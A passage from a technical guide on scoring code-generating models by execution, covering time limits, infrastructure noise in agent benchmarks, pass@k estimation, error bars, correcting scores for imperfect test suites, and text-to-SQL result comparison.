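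A time limit set as a multiple of the reference's time allows for clumsy code but not for a much slower algorithm. Suppose the reference takes a number of steps proportional to the input size, and a correct generated program takes a number proportional to its square. On an input of 100,000 items, the generated program may need 100,000 times as many steps, which would exceed the limit for any reasonable value of $k$. It will still pass on small inputs, like the naive program in the tree example.

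Running times can differ so much between tasks that a maximum is useful too. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of machine-checked proofs about cryptographic code. Its harness checks proofs instead of running tests, but a proof check can also run indefinitely. Some of the human-written proofs took milliseconds to check and others took hours. A single short limit would make valid proofs fail, while a single long one could let the harness waste hours on each bad attempt.

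Rao and colleagues checked every human-written proof three times under very long time limits, and every run finished. They then multiplied the measured times by a safety margin, which was larger for the slow proofs because their times varied more. All limits were between 120 and 10,800 seconds (three hours). Measuring several times matters because a single run may be unusually quick, which would make the limit too tight.

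### When the reference runs out of time

If the reference itself times out on an input, there is no expected output for that test. As with crashes, the harness must not treat this as a result for other programs to match. Evaluators have a few options:

1. Run the reference again with a much larger limit. They need to do this only once and can store the output.
2. Write a faster reference and compare it with the old one on smaller inputs.
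3. Make the input smaller.
4. Drop the test.

Even if the reference finishes, other correct programs may not. In one problem that Chambon and colleagues examined, the generated inputs were so large that only 2 of 17 correct human-written programs still passed. The new tests rejected all the wrong programs, about 5% of which had passed the original tests, but mainly because nearly all programs timed out. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed correctness tests on which too many correct programs timed out.

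They treated their speed tests differently. Some correct programs should time out on these tests, because the purpose is to tell fast programs from slow ones. But a speed test is useless if every correct program times out on it or if they all finish in the same time.

### What to count and when to start counting

A time limit can apply to each test or to the whole suite. With a limit per test, the maximum time a bad program can run grows with the number of tests. EvalPlus averages 764 tests per task, so a program that loops forever on every input would take almost 13 minutes at 1 second per test. EvalPlus normally avoids this by stopping at the first failed test.

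A time limit on the whole suite caps the total running time, but it makes each test's result depend on the other tests. Adding 50 valid tests could make a correct program run out of time. One endless run would also use up all the remaining time, so the tests after it would never run. It is usually better to set a limit for each test, with a generous limit on the suite as a backup.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to measure wall-clock time or processor time. *Wall-clock time* is the time that passes on an ordinary clock. *Processor time* is only the time a processor spends working on the program. If two programs share one processor equally and each needs 4 seconds of work, both finish after about 8 seconds of wall-clock time, but each uses 4 seconds of processor time. A 5-second limit would stop both programs if it applied to wall-clock time and neither if it applied to processor time.

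Processor time is fairer than wall-clock time on a busy machine, but it isn't enough by itself. A program waiting for input that never comes uses almost no processor time, so a processor-time limit would let it wait forever. A program that uses eight processors at once can use eight seconds of processor time in one second. A busy machine can also increase a program's processor time, because other programs compete with it for memory. A harness can judge programs by processor time and use a longer wall-clock limit to catch those that are only waiting.

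Another option is to limit the number of steps or processor instructions. For the year one trillion, `leap_slow` performs the same 262.5 billion subtractions on any machine, however busy it is. With a limit of a billion subtractions, the verdict would be the same every time.

Step counts are a poor measure of running time. A single line of Python can add two numbers or sort a million, so a limit on lines executed would let some very slow programs through. Processor instructions are more uniform, but some still take much longer than others, and counting them leaves out time the program spends waiting. Counting can also slow the program down. Chambon and colleagues measured wall-clock time for their training because users care about how long a program takes and, as they note, instruction counts are a less direct measure of that.

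When the clock starts can matter as much as the kind of clock. If the measured time includes compiling the program and starting the language's runtime, those steps may take up most of it for a short Java test. One of the harnesses that Chambon and colleagues describe compiles each program once, then starts the clock and runs all the tests one after another in the same process. This excludes start-up time, but a library loaded during the first test is already in memory for the second, so identical tests can take different times depending on their position. A harness should time the reference and predicted programs in the same way.

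### Stopping a run and recording it

Stopping a program reliably is harder than it sounds. A simple method is to raise an exception inside the program's own process when the time is up. This program would catch it and carry on:

```python
while True:
    try:
        search()
    except:
        pass
```

A bare `except` in a generated program catches every exception, including the timeout exception from the harness, so the harness should run the program in a separate process and have the operating system kill it when the time limit expires.

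The program may also have started other processes, called child processes, which can keep running after the harness kills the program. They continue to use the processor and memory, which can slow down later tests until correct programs time out. A child process may also keep the output channel open, so that a harness waiting for the end of the output waits forever. The harness can avoid both problems by running the program and all its children in one group or container and killing everything in it.

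Execution accuracy scores a timeout as zero, the same as a wrong answer, but the harness should record the two separately. Nogueira and colleagues distinguish six outcomes, which are passed, failed, timeout, error, failure to compile, and no code at all. Evaluators can then rerun only the timeouts, and a sudden rise in timeouts across all models suggests a fault in the machines. Storing the time limit, the run time, and the machine used for each run also helps. Programs that run out of memory should have their own category, since more time would not help them.

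### Local and isolated machines

Chambon and colleagues compared two ways of running the same programs. In *local* execution, the programs ran on the machines that were training the language model and competed with the training for processors and memory. In *isolated* execution, the harness sent them to a separate service that reserves processor capacity for each run.

With a limit of 10 seconds, the two gave similar scores, because almost all correct programs had enough time on both. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, the scores were very different. The table shows pass@1, which here is the average share of generated programs that passed:

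| Model | Isolated, 0.1 s | Local, 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, standard training | 0.84% | 17.91% |
| 32B, trained to write fast programs | 0.57% | 18.71% |
| 7B, standard training | 0.28% | 14.09% |
| 7B, trained to write fast programs | 0.56% | 11.20% |

The local scores are 20 to 50 times as high for the same programs, even though the local machines were crowded. The isolated service has more overhead for each run, which makes a large difference when the limit is only 0.1 seconds, so the scores mostly measured the harness. At both sizes, the version that scores higher on the isolated service scores lower locally. The isolated scores are all below 1%, so their order is weak evidence about the models.

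Local execution was faster but erratic. Chambon and colleagues repeatedly ran unchanged programs on 23 problems and ranked their speed against human-written solutions. The best and worst ranks for the same problem differed by 41 percentage points on average, so a program could look faster than most human solutions on one run and slower than most on the next.

They also reran 724 timing jobs on one of the local machines under different amounts of artificial load. With no added load, 294 jobs (41%) failed to complete. With extra work equal to half of the machine's processor capacity, 485 (67%) failed, and with twice its capacity, 613 (85%) did. The causes included memory failures and crashes as well as very slow runs, so not all of these were timeouts. Failures rose with load, though these jobs were heavier than ordinary correctness tests. EvalPlus warns users about the same problem on a smaller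 scale, such as when running 64 tests in parallel on a machine with 4 processor cores.

### Spurious timeouts and retries

As with flaky tests, small failure rates add up over a suite. Suppose a correct program has a probability $f$ of timing out on each test for reasons unrelated to the program, and these events are independent. The probability that it fails at least one of $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

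If $f$ is 0.1% and there are 100 tests, the harness rejects 9.5% of correct programs. With 764 tests, the average for EvalPlus, it would reject 53%. Keeping the figure below 1% with 100 tests requires an $f$ of about 0.01% or less. Longer test suites are better at finding faults, but they also need more reliable machines. Chambon and colleagues use the same formula for failures of their remote service, where a test returns no usable result.

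Running a timed-out test again can keep a correct program from being rejected. If each run has a 0.1% chance of timing out and the two runs are independent, the chance that both time out is one in a million, and a suite of 100 tests rejects only 0.01% of correct programs. But if the machine is overloaded for ten minutes, an immediate second run is almost as likely to time out as the first.

Chambon and colleagues observed slow spells of this kind when they monitored the isolated service during 13 training runs. They found four short bursts in three of the runs. In the worst burst, the share of programs for which the service gave a usable result without help fell from an average of 97% to 54%, and the share of timeouts rose to 14%. Other runs with the same settings had no such bursts. At the worst moment the service reported no outright infrastructure errors, so an alarm based only on those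 would have missed the problem.

When spurious timeouts come in bursts, the formula overstates how many programs they affect, because many of the timeouts fall on the same few programs. But bursts can distort a comparison of models more than evenly spread timeouts do. If one model's programs happen to run during a slow period and another's do not, the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the programs. Mixing the programs from all the models in one queue helps.

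Retries are more useful after a delay or on another machine. The harness can also rerun the reference at the same time. If the reference takes much longer than it did when the evaluators set the limit, the machine probably caused the timeout, and they should discard the results from that period. Every model should get the same number of retries, because each retry gives a program that runs close to the limit another chance to pass.

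Retrying a test on a different kind of machine can introduce errors. When the isolated service repeatedly failed to return a result, Chambon and colleagues ran the test locally. For speed tests, they counted a local success as a timeout, because the local machine might have been faster than the service. For correctness tests, where this rule would have failed correct programs, they used the local result.

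### Limits on an agent's work

Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the output. These benchmarks set one time limit for the agent's work and another for the tests the harness runs afterward. The first limit covers everything the agent does before it submits its result, normally including the time the model takes to respond. The limits discussed so far are of the second kind.

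The time limit for writing a program is separate from the time limit for running it. An agent could spend two hours writing a leap-year function that answers in a microsecond, or ten seconds writing `leap_loop`, which times out. If the agent runs out of time, there may be no finished program to judge, so the harness should record this separately from a finished program that timed out.

An agent also runs programs while it works, so it depends on the machine in more ways than a finished program does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same time limits, under six resource allocations ranging from exactly the recommended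 amount to no limit.

At the strictest setting, 5.8% of the attempts ended in infrastructure errors. One reason was that the software used the recommended amount as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit, so it killed any task whose memory use exceeded that amount even momentarily. Errors fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit.

Scores did not closely track the error rate. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, scores changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the share of solved tasks rose by almost 4 points because the extra resources began to help the agent solve tasks it could not solve before. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest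 setting.

In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some language models start by installing a large set of Python libraries for data analysis. With little memory, the installation fails before the agent has written any code. Other language models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours models that happen to use little memory, and a generous one favours models that make good use of heavy tools. Either limit can be a fair test, but scores from different limits are not comparable.

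The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in existing software. With five times the usual memory, the score rose by only 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed allocation and the maximum separately, choosing them so that scores at the two differ by no more than chance. It also advises being sceptical of differences under 3 points between agents unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

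In *TideSand*, a paper on sharing machines between agents, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated 10 of an agent's commands 10 times each under three allocations of processors and memory. With fewer resources, the commands took longer and their times varied more. When several agents shared an overcommitted machine, some benchmark scores fell and others rose. The higher scores are also errors, because they differ from what the agent would have achieved with its intended resources.

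One remedy for slowdowns on a busy machine is to delay a command until the machine has enough free capacity, then run it at full speed. The agent sees a delay before the command starts as a slow response from the model, whereas a slowdown during the command affects any measurement the agent makes and may lead it to reject a good program as too slow. On AlgoTune, a benchmark where agents try to make programs faster, a system that delays commands this way reduced the error in the scores by a factor of 19. Waiting still counts against the agent's overall time limit, so this works best when that limit is generous.

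Terminal-Bench has moved towards generous limits. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that eight tasks in version 2.0 had budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they needed and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour limit on the agent's work, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

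One exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time, so even an eight-hour limit can affect some models more than others. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on the benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. It also sometimes exceeded the output length limit, which the maintainers had not raised to the maximum.

Terminal-Bench also changed its version numbers to show what evaluators must rerun after an update. A change to the agent's resources or time limit raises the first number, and evaluators must run the agents again. A correction to the tests raises the second number, and evaluators need only rerun the tests on the stored results.

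## Turning verdicts into a score and correcting it

The harness records a pass or fail for each test, and evaluators combine these verdicts into a score. The score depends on the formula they choose and on chance, because a model might do better or worse on other tasks or on a second attempt. It also depends on how often the tests accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. Evaluators can estimate these error rates and correct the score for them, as long as the rates hold for the model they are scoring.

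### Strict accuracy and the average share of tests passed

On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues reported execution accuracy, under the name strict accuracy, alongside the average share of tests passed:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\mathbf{1}\left[P_i(x_{ij}) = y_{ij}\right]$$

This score uses the same formula as execution accuracy, except that it takes the mean over the tests instead of the product. Hendrycks and colleagues added it because models in 2021 solved so few problems that execution accuracy could fail to show progress. On competition problems, for example, GPT-Neo passed 6.54% of the tests but solved none of the problems.

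The trouble is that a program can pass many tests without doing the task at all:

```python
def leap_never(year):
    return False
```

In a 400-year cycle, 303 years are not leap years, so this function passes about 76% of tests on randomly drawn years. If a benchmark had 100 yes-or-no tasks like this one, a model A that wrote a constant function for each task would score about 76% on the average and 0% on strict accuracy. A model B that solved 60 tasks and wrote programs that crashed on the other 40 would score 60% on both. A would rank first by the average, although it solved no tasks. Chen and colleagues reported only strict accuracy when they tested Codex on APPS.

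One compromise is to average the share of tests passed in each of Avagian's groups of inputs, one for each requirement of a task. With the four leap-year groups weighted equally, `leap_never` drops from 76% to 50% and the function that checks only for divisibility by 4 drops from 99% to 75%, so both still get a lot of credit.

In Avagian's experiments, Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored higher than Phi-3 on the grouped average (13.25 against 12.94) but solved slightly fewer tasks (4.76% against 5.00%). The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that Avagian treats the two models as about equal. Across repeated attempts, the grouped average varied less than strict accuracy for the strongest model but more for the three weakest. The grouped average may be useful for following a model's progress, but it doesn't estimate the share of programs that are correct.

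### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs for a task passes. If each program passes with probability $s$, independently of the others, pass@k is $1-(1-s)^k$. Evaluators don't know $s$, and drawing *k* programs to see whether any passes gives a noisy estimate, because each task yields only a 0 or a 1.

Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ of programs, count the number $c$ that pass, and calculate

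$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* programs, and the numerator is the number of those choices in which all *k* fail. The fraction is therefore the share of choices with no passing program.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The programs in any particular set of *k* are independent samples, so all of them fail with probability $(1-s)^k$. The fraction averages over all such sets, so its expected value is also $(1-s)^k$.

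For example, suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Substituting 3/10 for $s$ instead gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. This is lower because it is equivalent to putting each program back before drawing the next, whereas without replacement each failure drawn leaves fewer failures to draw.

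A smaller case shows that the shortcut is too low on average. Let $s$ be 0.5 and draw two programs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75:

| Programs that pass | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The curve $1-(1-s)^k$ flattens as $s$ rises, so a count that is too high by chance raises the shortcut's estimate by less than an equally low count reduces it. The shortcut's estimate is therefore too low on average. Chen and colleagues found that some of this gap remained even when $n$ was more than five times $k$. Since the gap shrinks as $n$ grows, a model can seem to improve just because somebody drew more samples from it.

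Evaluators have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Codex's average pass@1 on HumanEval was 28.8%, and calculating pass@10 as if every task had that success rate gives 96.7%. The measured figure was 46.8%, because Codex hardly ever solved some of the tasks, however many programs it wrote.

A user who needs the program to work every time may care more about the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^k and estimated by $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both measures for coding agents. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

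### How much of a score is chance

If a model writes one program for each of $N$ tasks and solves a share $q$ of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

HumanEval has 164 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 42% to 58%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 tasks.

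This formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks, as Miller (2024) does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and some from which program the model writes for each task. Averaging over several programs per task reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 164 such tasks, the standard error falls from 3.9 points with one program per task to 2.8 with four, and it stays above about 2.3 however many programs are sampled.

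Related tasks give less information than independent ones. A model tends to get all translations of a question right or all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this in a set of 250 mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. The same should apply to a benchmark that repeats each programming task in several programming languages.

Agents add more randomness because they take many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two agent frameworks at two temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a paper based on a single run could have reported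 either figure.

Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change the result. In one pair of runs, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run searched a single file and eventually patched the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

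Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can also change the average. One agent in the Bjarnason study scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

To compare two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs that each needs as

$$2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

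Repeating a benchmark shows how much scores vary between runs on the same tasks, but not whether the higher-scoring agent would also score higher on different tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises evaluations that use run-to-run variation as their only measure of uncertainty.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose this happens on 164 tasks:

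| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 72 | 16 |
| A fails | 4 | 72 |

Model A scores 53.7% and model B scores 46.3%, a difference of 7.3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 5.5 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

In a paired comparison, a task counts as +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail, as happens on 144 tasks. The standard error of the average is 2.7 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead is 2.1 to 12.5 points.

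McNemar's test uses the same 20 tasks. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then be 1.2%.

Pairing helps most when the models tend to fail the same tasks. Wang estimates that two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. Also averaging over many programs per task reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

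Many published score differences are too small to resolve with the number of tasks used. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) classifies 11 of its 40 pairs of language models as unresolved. For one close pair, the approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, which are practically the same evidence but fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

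### The test suite as an imperfect test

Confidence intervals allow for chance, but a suite that accepts wrong programs will go on accepting them however many tasks there are. Let $p$ be the true share of correct programs. Let $a$ be the *false-accept rate*, the share of wrong programs that pass, and $b$ the *false-reject rate*, the share of correct programs that fail. The expected score is

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

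Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs are correct, $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 2%. Then 588 correct programs and 40 wrong ones pass, and the score is 62.8% instead of 60%. Evaluators who know both error rates can work backwards:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.628-0.10}{0.88} = 0.60$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and the algebra is the same for test suites.

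The two kinds of error cancel out when $p$ equals $a/(a+b)$, which is 83% in this example. The score is too high when $p$ is below that value and too low when it is above. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 93.6%, and even a perfect model would score only 98%. False rejects therefore matter more as models improve, and false accepts matter less.

### Error rates that differ between models

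Now suppose the false-reject rate is 2% for two models, but the suite accepts 5% of one model's wrong programs and 15% of the other's:

| | True share correct | False-accept rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 5% | 60.8% |
| Model B | 58% | 15% | 63.1% |

The worse model gets the higher score. Correcting both scores with a shared false-accept rate of 10% still leaves B ahead, with 60.4% to A's 57.7%. A shared correction can't change the order because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concludes that evaluators need to justify sharing error rates between models, especially when the scores are close.

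The EvalPlus results suggest how large the differences can be. If the extended tests are taken as the truth, the scores reported for three models on HumanEval imply these error rates for the original tests:

| Model | Passed original tests | Wrong programs among them | All wrong programs | Share of passing programs that are wrong | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 20 | 39 | 14% | 51% |
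| ChatGPT | 120 | 16 | 60 | 13% | 27% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 7 | 54 | 6% | 13% |

The original tests accepted about half of GPT-4's incorrect programs but only about an eighth of Phind-CodeLlama's. Correcting GPT-4's score with ChatGPT's false-accept rate would give 84%, but the extended tests give 76%. These rates are rough because the counts are small.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested many models on HumanEval and MBPP and checked the passing programs with the extended tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a similar correlation and extends it to CodeContests.

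Arithmetic explains some of this pattern, as it did for GPT-Neo on APPS. If a suite accepts 10% of every model's wrong programs and never rejects a correct one, 19% of the passing programs are wrong for a model that is right 30% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model that is right 90% of the time. The finding is still good evidence that a pass means less when it comes from a weak model. But it doesn't show that weak models have a higher $a$, and GPT-4 has the highest $a$ in the table above.

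### False accepts when there are many attempts

Pass@k gives a wrong program *k* chances to get through. Suppose a model never solves a certain task, but each of its wrong programs has a 2% chance of passing. The probability that at least one of 100 passes is

$$1-0.98^{100} = 0.87$$

The task will therefore appear solved 87% of the time at *k* = 100, compared with 2% at *k* = 1. False rejects usually matter less as *k* grows because another correct program may pass, but a larger *k* doesn't help if a faulty test rejects every correct program.

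The 87% figure comes from giving every wrong program the same 2% chance of being accepted. At the other extreme, every wrong program might pass the tests on 2% of the tasks, and none might pass on the others. The average false-accept rate would still be 2%, but only 2% of the unsolved tasks would appear solved, however large *k* was.

Real benchmarks seem to fall in between. Stroebl and colleagues found that most of the wrong programs that passed came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. In the sample of contest problems that Chambon and colleagues checked, the original tests accepted 8.27% of wrong programs on average, but they accepted more than 5% on only 81 problems.

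The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the share of programs that pass, so it can't correct pass@k using average error rates. Evaluators have to re-judge the passing programs for each task and recalculate pass@k from the number that are actually correct. Tasks where only one or two of 100 programs passed are a good place to start, because a single false accept can decide the result.

### Auditing the verdicts

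To estimate the error rates, evaluators need a sample of programs whose correctness they can establish by a better method. They can audit each model like this:

1. Write down what counts as correct, including which inputs are valid, before looking at any programs.
2. Draw one random sample from the programs that passed and another from those that failed.
3. Re-judge both samples with a much stronger test suite, a proof, or experts who don't know the original verdicts or which model wrote the programs.
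4. Calculate the share $f$ of the sampled passing programs that are wrong and the share $g$ of the sampled failing programs that are correct, with a confidence interval for each.
5. Correct the score and calculate $a$ and $b$.
6. Report the original score, the corrected score and the audit counts.

The shares $f$ and $g$ are not the same as $a$ and $b$, because they are shares of the programs that passed or failed rather than of those that are wrong or correct. The conversion is

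$$p = q(1-f)+(1-q)g, \qquad a = \frac{qf}{1-p}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-q)g}{p}$$

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 1,000 tasks and 628 pass. The evaluators re-judge 200 passing programs and find 13 wrong, so $f$ is 6.5% (95% interval 3.8% to 10.8%). They also re-judge 200 failing programs and find 6 correct, so $g$ is 3% (1.4% to 6.4%). The corrected score is 59.8%, $a$ is 10.2%, and $b$ is 1.9%.

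The audit alone adds an uncertainty of about 2.3 points either way. If the 1,000 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set, the total uncertainty is about 3.6 points. Most of the audit's uncertainty comes from the passing programs, so it would have been better to audit about 280 passing programs and 120 failing ones. Lee and colleagues suggest auditing a small pilot sample first to find out where the remaining effort will help most.

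*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports an audit of 216 repaired programs that had passed tests from LiveCodeBench but differed from the reference repair. The programs were submitted to LeetCode, which has its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 4 of them, or 1.85% (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 4.7%). The paper calls this figure a false-positive rate, but it is an $f$, so it can't go into the Rogan–Gladen formula as $a$. The audit included no programs that had failed the LiveCodeBench tests, so it gives no information about $b$.

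Checking only the accepted programs can miss most of the errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), in which agents rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own tests, of which 24 caused false rejects and 2 caused false accepts. One sign of a defect was that three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had used a scale factor missing from the specification.

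### When the correction fails

The most common problem is using error rates from one model to correct another's score. This can go wrong even if each task's tests accept wrong programs at the same rate for every model. Suppose half of the tasks have tests that accept 20% of wrong programs and the other half have perfect tests. If all of one model's wrong programs are in the first half and all of another's are in the second, their false-accept rates are 20% and zero. Error rates from human contest submissions may not fit a language model for the same reason, and rates from an ordinary model may not fit one trained to pass those particular tests.

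The correction also becomes unstable when the tests are poor. Suppose evaluators measure $a$ on $m_0$ programs known to be wrong and $b$ on $m_1$ programs known to be correct, then score a model on $n$ tasks. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_1}\right]$$

When $a$ is 51%, as it is for GPT-4 on the original HumanEval tests, and $b$ is zero, dividing by $1-a-b$ roughly doubles the standard error. If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, correct and wrong programs are equally likely to pass, and no correction is possible.

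The formula can also give impossible answers. If a model scores 3% and the false-accept rate is 5%, the corrected score is negative. Evaluators can report zero as the estimate, but they should also give the upper end of the interval. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a language model judge reported no problems in a batch of work. Only human checks, not the correction, could recover the true rate.

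The same paper warns against measuring an error rate at one level and applying it at another. In program testing, the share of wrong programs that pass a single test is not the false-accept rate of the whole suite.

An audit can also be too small. Even if all 30 passing programs in a sample are correct, nearly 10% of all passing programs could still be wrong. And if the stronger tests or the experts' judgments are based on the same misreading of the task as the original tests, the audit will count wrong programs as correct.

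### What to report

Miller recommends giving the number of tasks and the standard error next to every score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* asks evaluators to say whether a score is corrected and which sources of randomness its interval covers. For somebody else to reproduce an execution accuracy score, a report also needs to describe the programs, the tests and the machines. The full list is:

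- the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and the number of programs sampled per task
- the benchmark version, the number of tasks, and any tasks left out, with the reason
- the version of the test suite, the source of the expected outputs, and the comparison rule, with any tolerances and checkers
- the time and memory limits, the type of machine, the library versions and the rule for retries
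- for agents, the framework, the tools, the limits on their work and the number of complete runs
- the formula for the score, including *k* and the estimator for pass@k
- the standard error or interval, what it covers, and any allowance for related tasks
- for comparisons, the paired difference with its interval, and how many tasks only one of the models solved
- for a corrected score, the original score, the correction formula, the audit counts, the method of re-judging, and whether each model had its own audit
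- every generated program with its verdict on each test, so that others can rescore it if the tests turn out to be wrong

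## Scoring database queries by their results

"Execution accuracy" is the standard name for the metric in text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into an SQL query. The harness runs the predicted query and the reference query on the same test database and compares their results.

Here the query is the program and the database is its input. A database may hold thousands of rows, but most benchmarks supply only one database per question, so each query gets a single test. BIRD, a popular benchmark, works this way. Its public development set has 1,534 questions about 11 databases in fields such as education, healthcare and sport.

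### A wrong query that returns the right rows

Suppose the question is "Which people aged 34 or over have Alice in their name?" and the database has this table, called `people`:

| name | age |
|---|---|
| Alice Young | 41 |
| Alice Moor | 34 |
| Bob Reed | 29 |

Here are the reference query and a predicted query:

```sql
-- reference
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%';

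-- predicted
SELECT name FROM people WHERE name LIKE '%Alice%';
```

`SELECT name` chooses the column to return, `WHERE` gives the conditions a row must meet, and `LIKE '%Alice%'` matches any name containing "Alice". The predicted query leaves out the condition on age. Every Alice in the table happens to be at least 34, so both queries return Alice Young and Alice Moor, and the harness marks the predicted query correct.

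Adding a row for Alice Cole, aged 33, exposes the fault, because the reference query still returns two names but the predicted query returns three. Adding other rows, however many, would not expose it if none of them was an Alice under 34.

Exposing other faults requires different rows. A query with `age > 34` fails on the original table because it wrongly leaves out Alice Moor, but it would pass if she were 35. Matching empty results are especially weak evidence that a query is correct. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that when test data are sparse, many wrong queries return nothing and so match a reference that also returns nothing.

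In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in a BIRD reference query that BIRD's data did not expose. The question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The query sorted the lap times as text, which puts "2:05" after "11:00" because the character 2 comes after 1. They corrected the query and added an 11-minute lap to the data to catch any predicted query that sorted the same way.

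### Sets, multisets and ordered lists

The harness also needs a rule for comparing the two result tables. It can compare them as ordered lists, as multisets (which ignore order but count repeats) or as sets (which ignore both). Suppose the reference returns the ages 34, 34 and 41, in that order:

| Predicted result | Ordered list | Multiset | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 34, 41 | match | match | match |
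| 41, 34, 34 | no match | match | match |
| 34, 41 | no match | no match | match |
| 34, 41, 41 | no match | no match | match |
| 34, 34 | no match | no match | no match |

A query can return its rows in any order unless it has an `ORDER BY` clause, so comparing row order makes sense only when the question asks for a specific order.

BIRD uses the set rule for every question. For a predicted query $P$, a reference query $Q$ and a test database $D$, the results match if every possible row $r$ satisfies

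$$r \in P(D) \leftrightarrow r \in Q(D)$$

Each result must contain every row that appears in the other. `DISTINCT` removes duplicate rows, so `SELECT age` and `SELECT DISTINCT age` always match under this rule. A query that should list people from oldest to youngest can return them in any order and still pass. Duplicates still matter inside a calculation. On the three ages above, `COUNT(age)` returns 3 and `COUNT(DISTINCT age)` returns 2, so those queries do not match.

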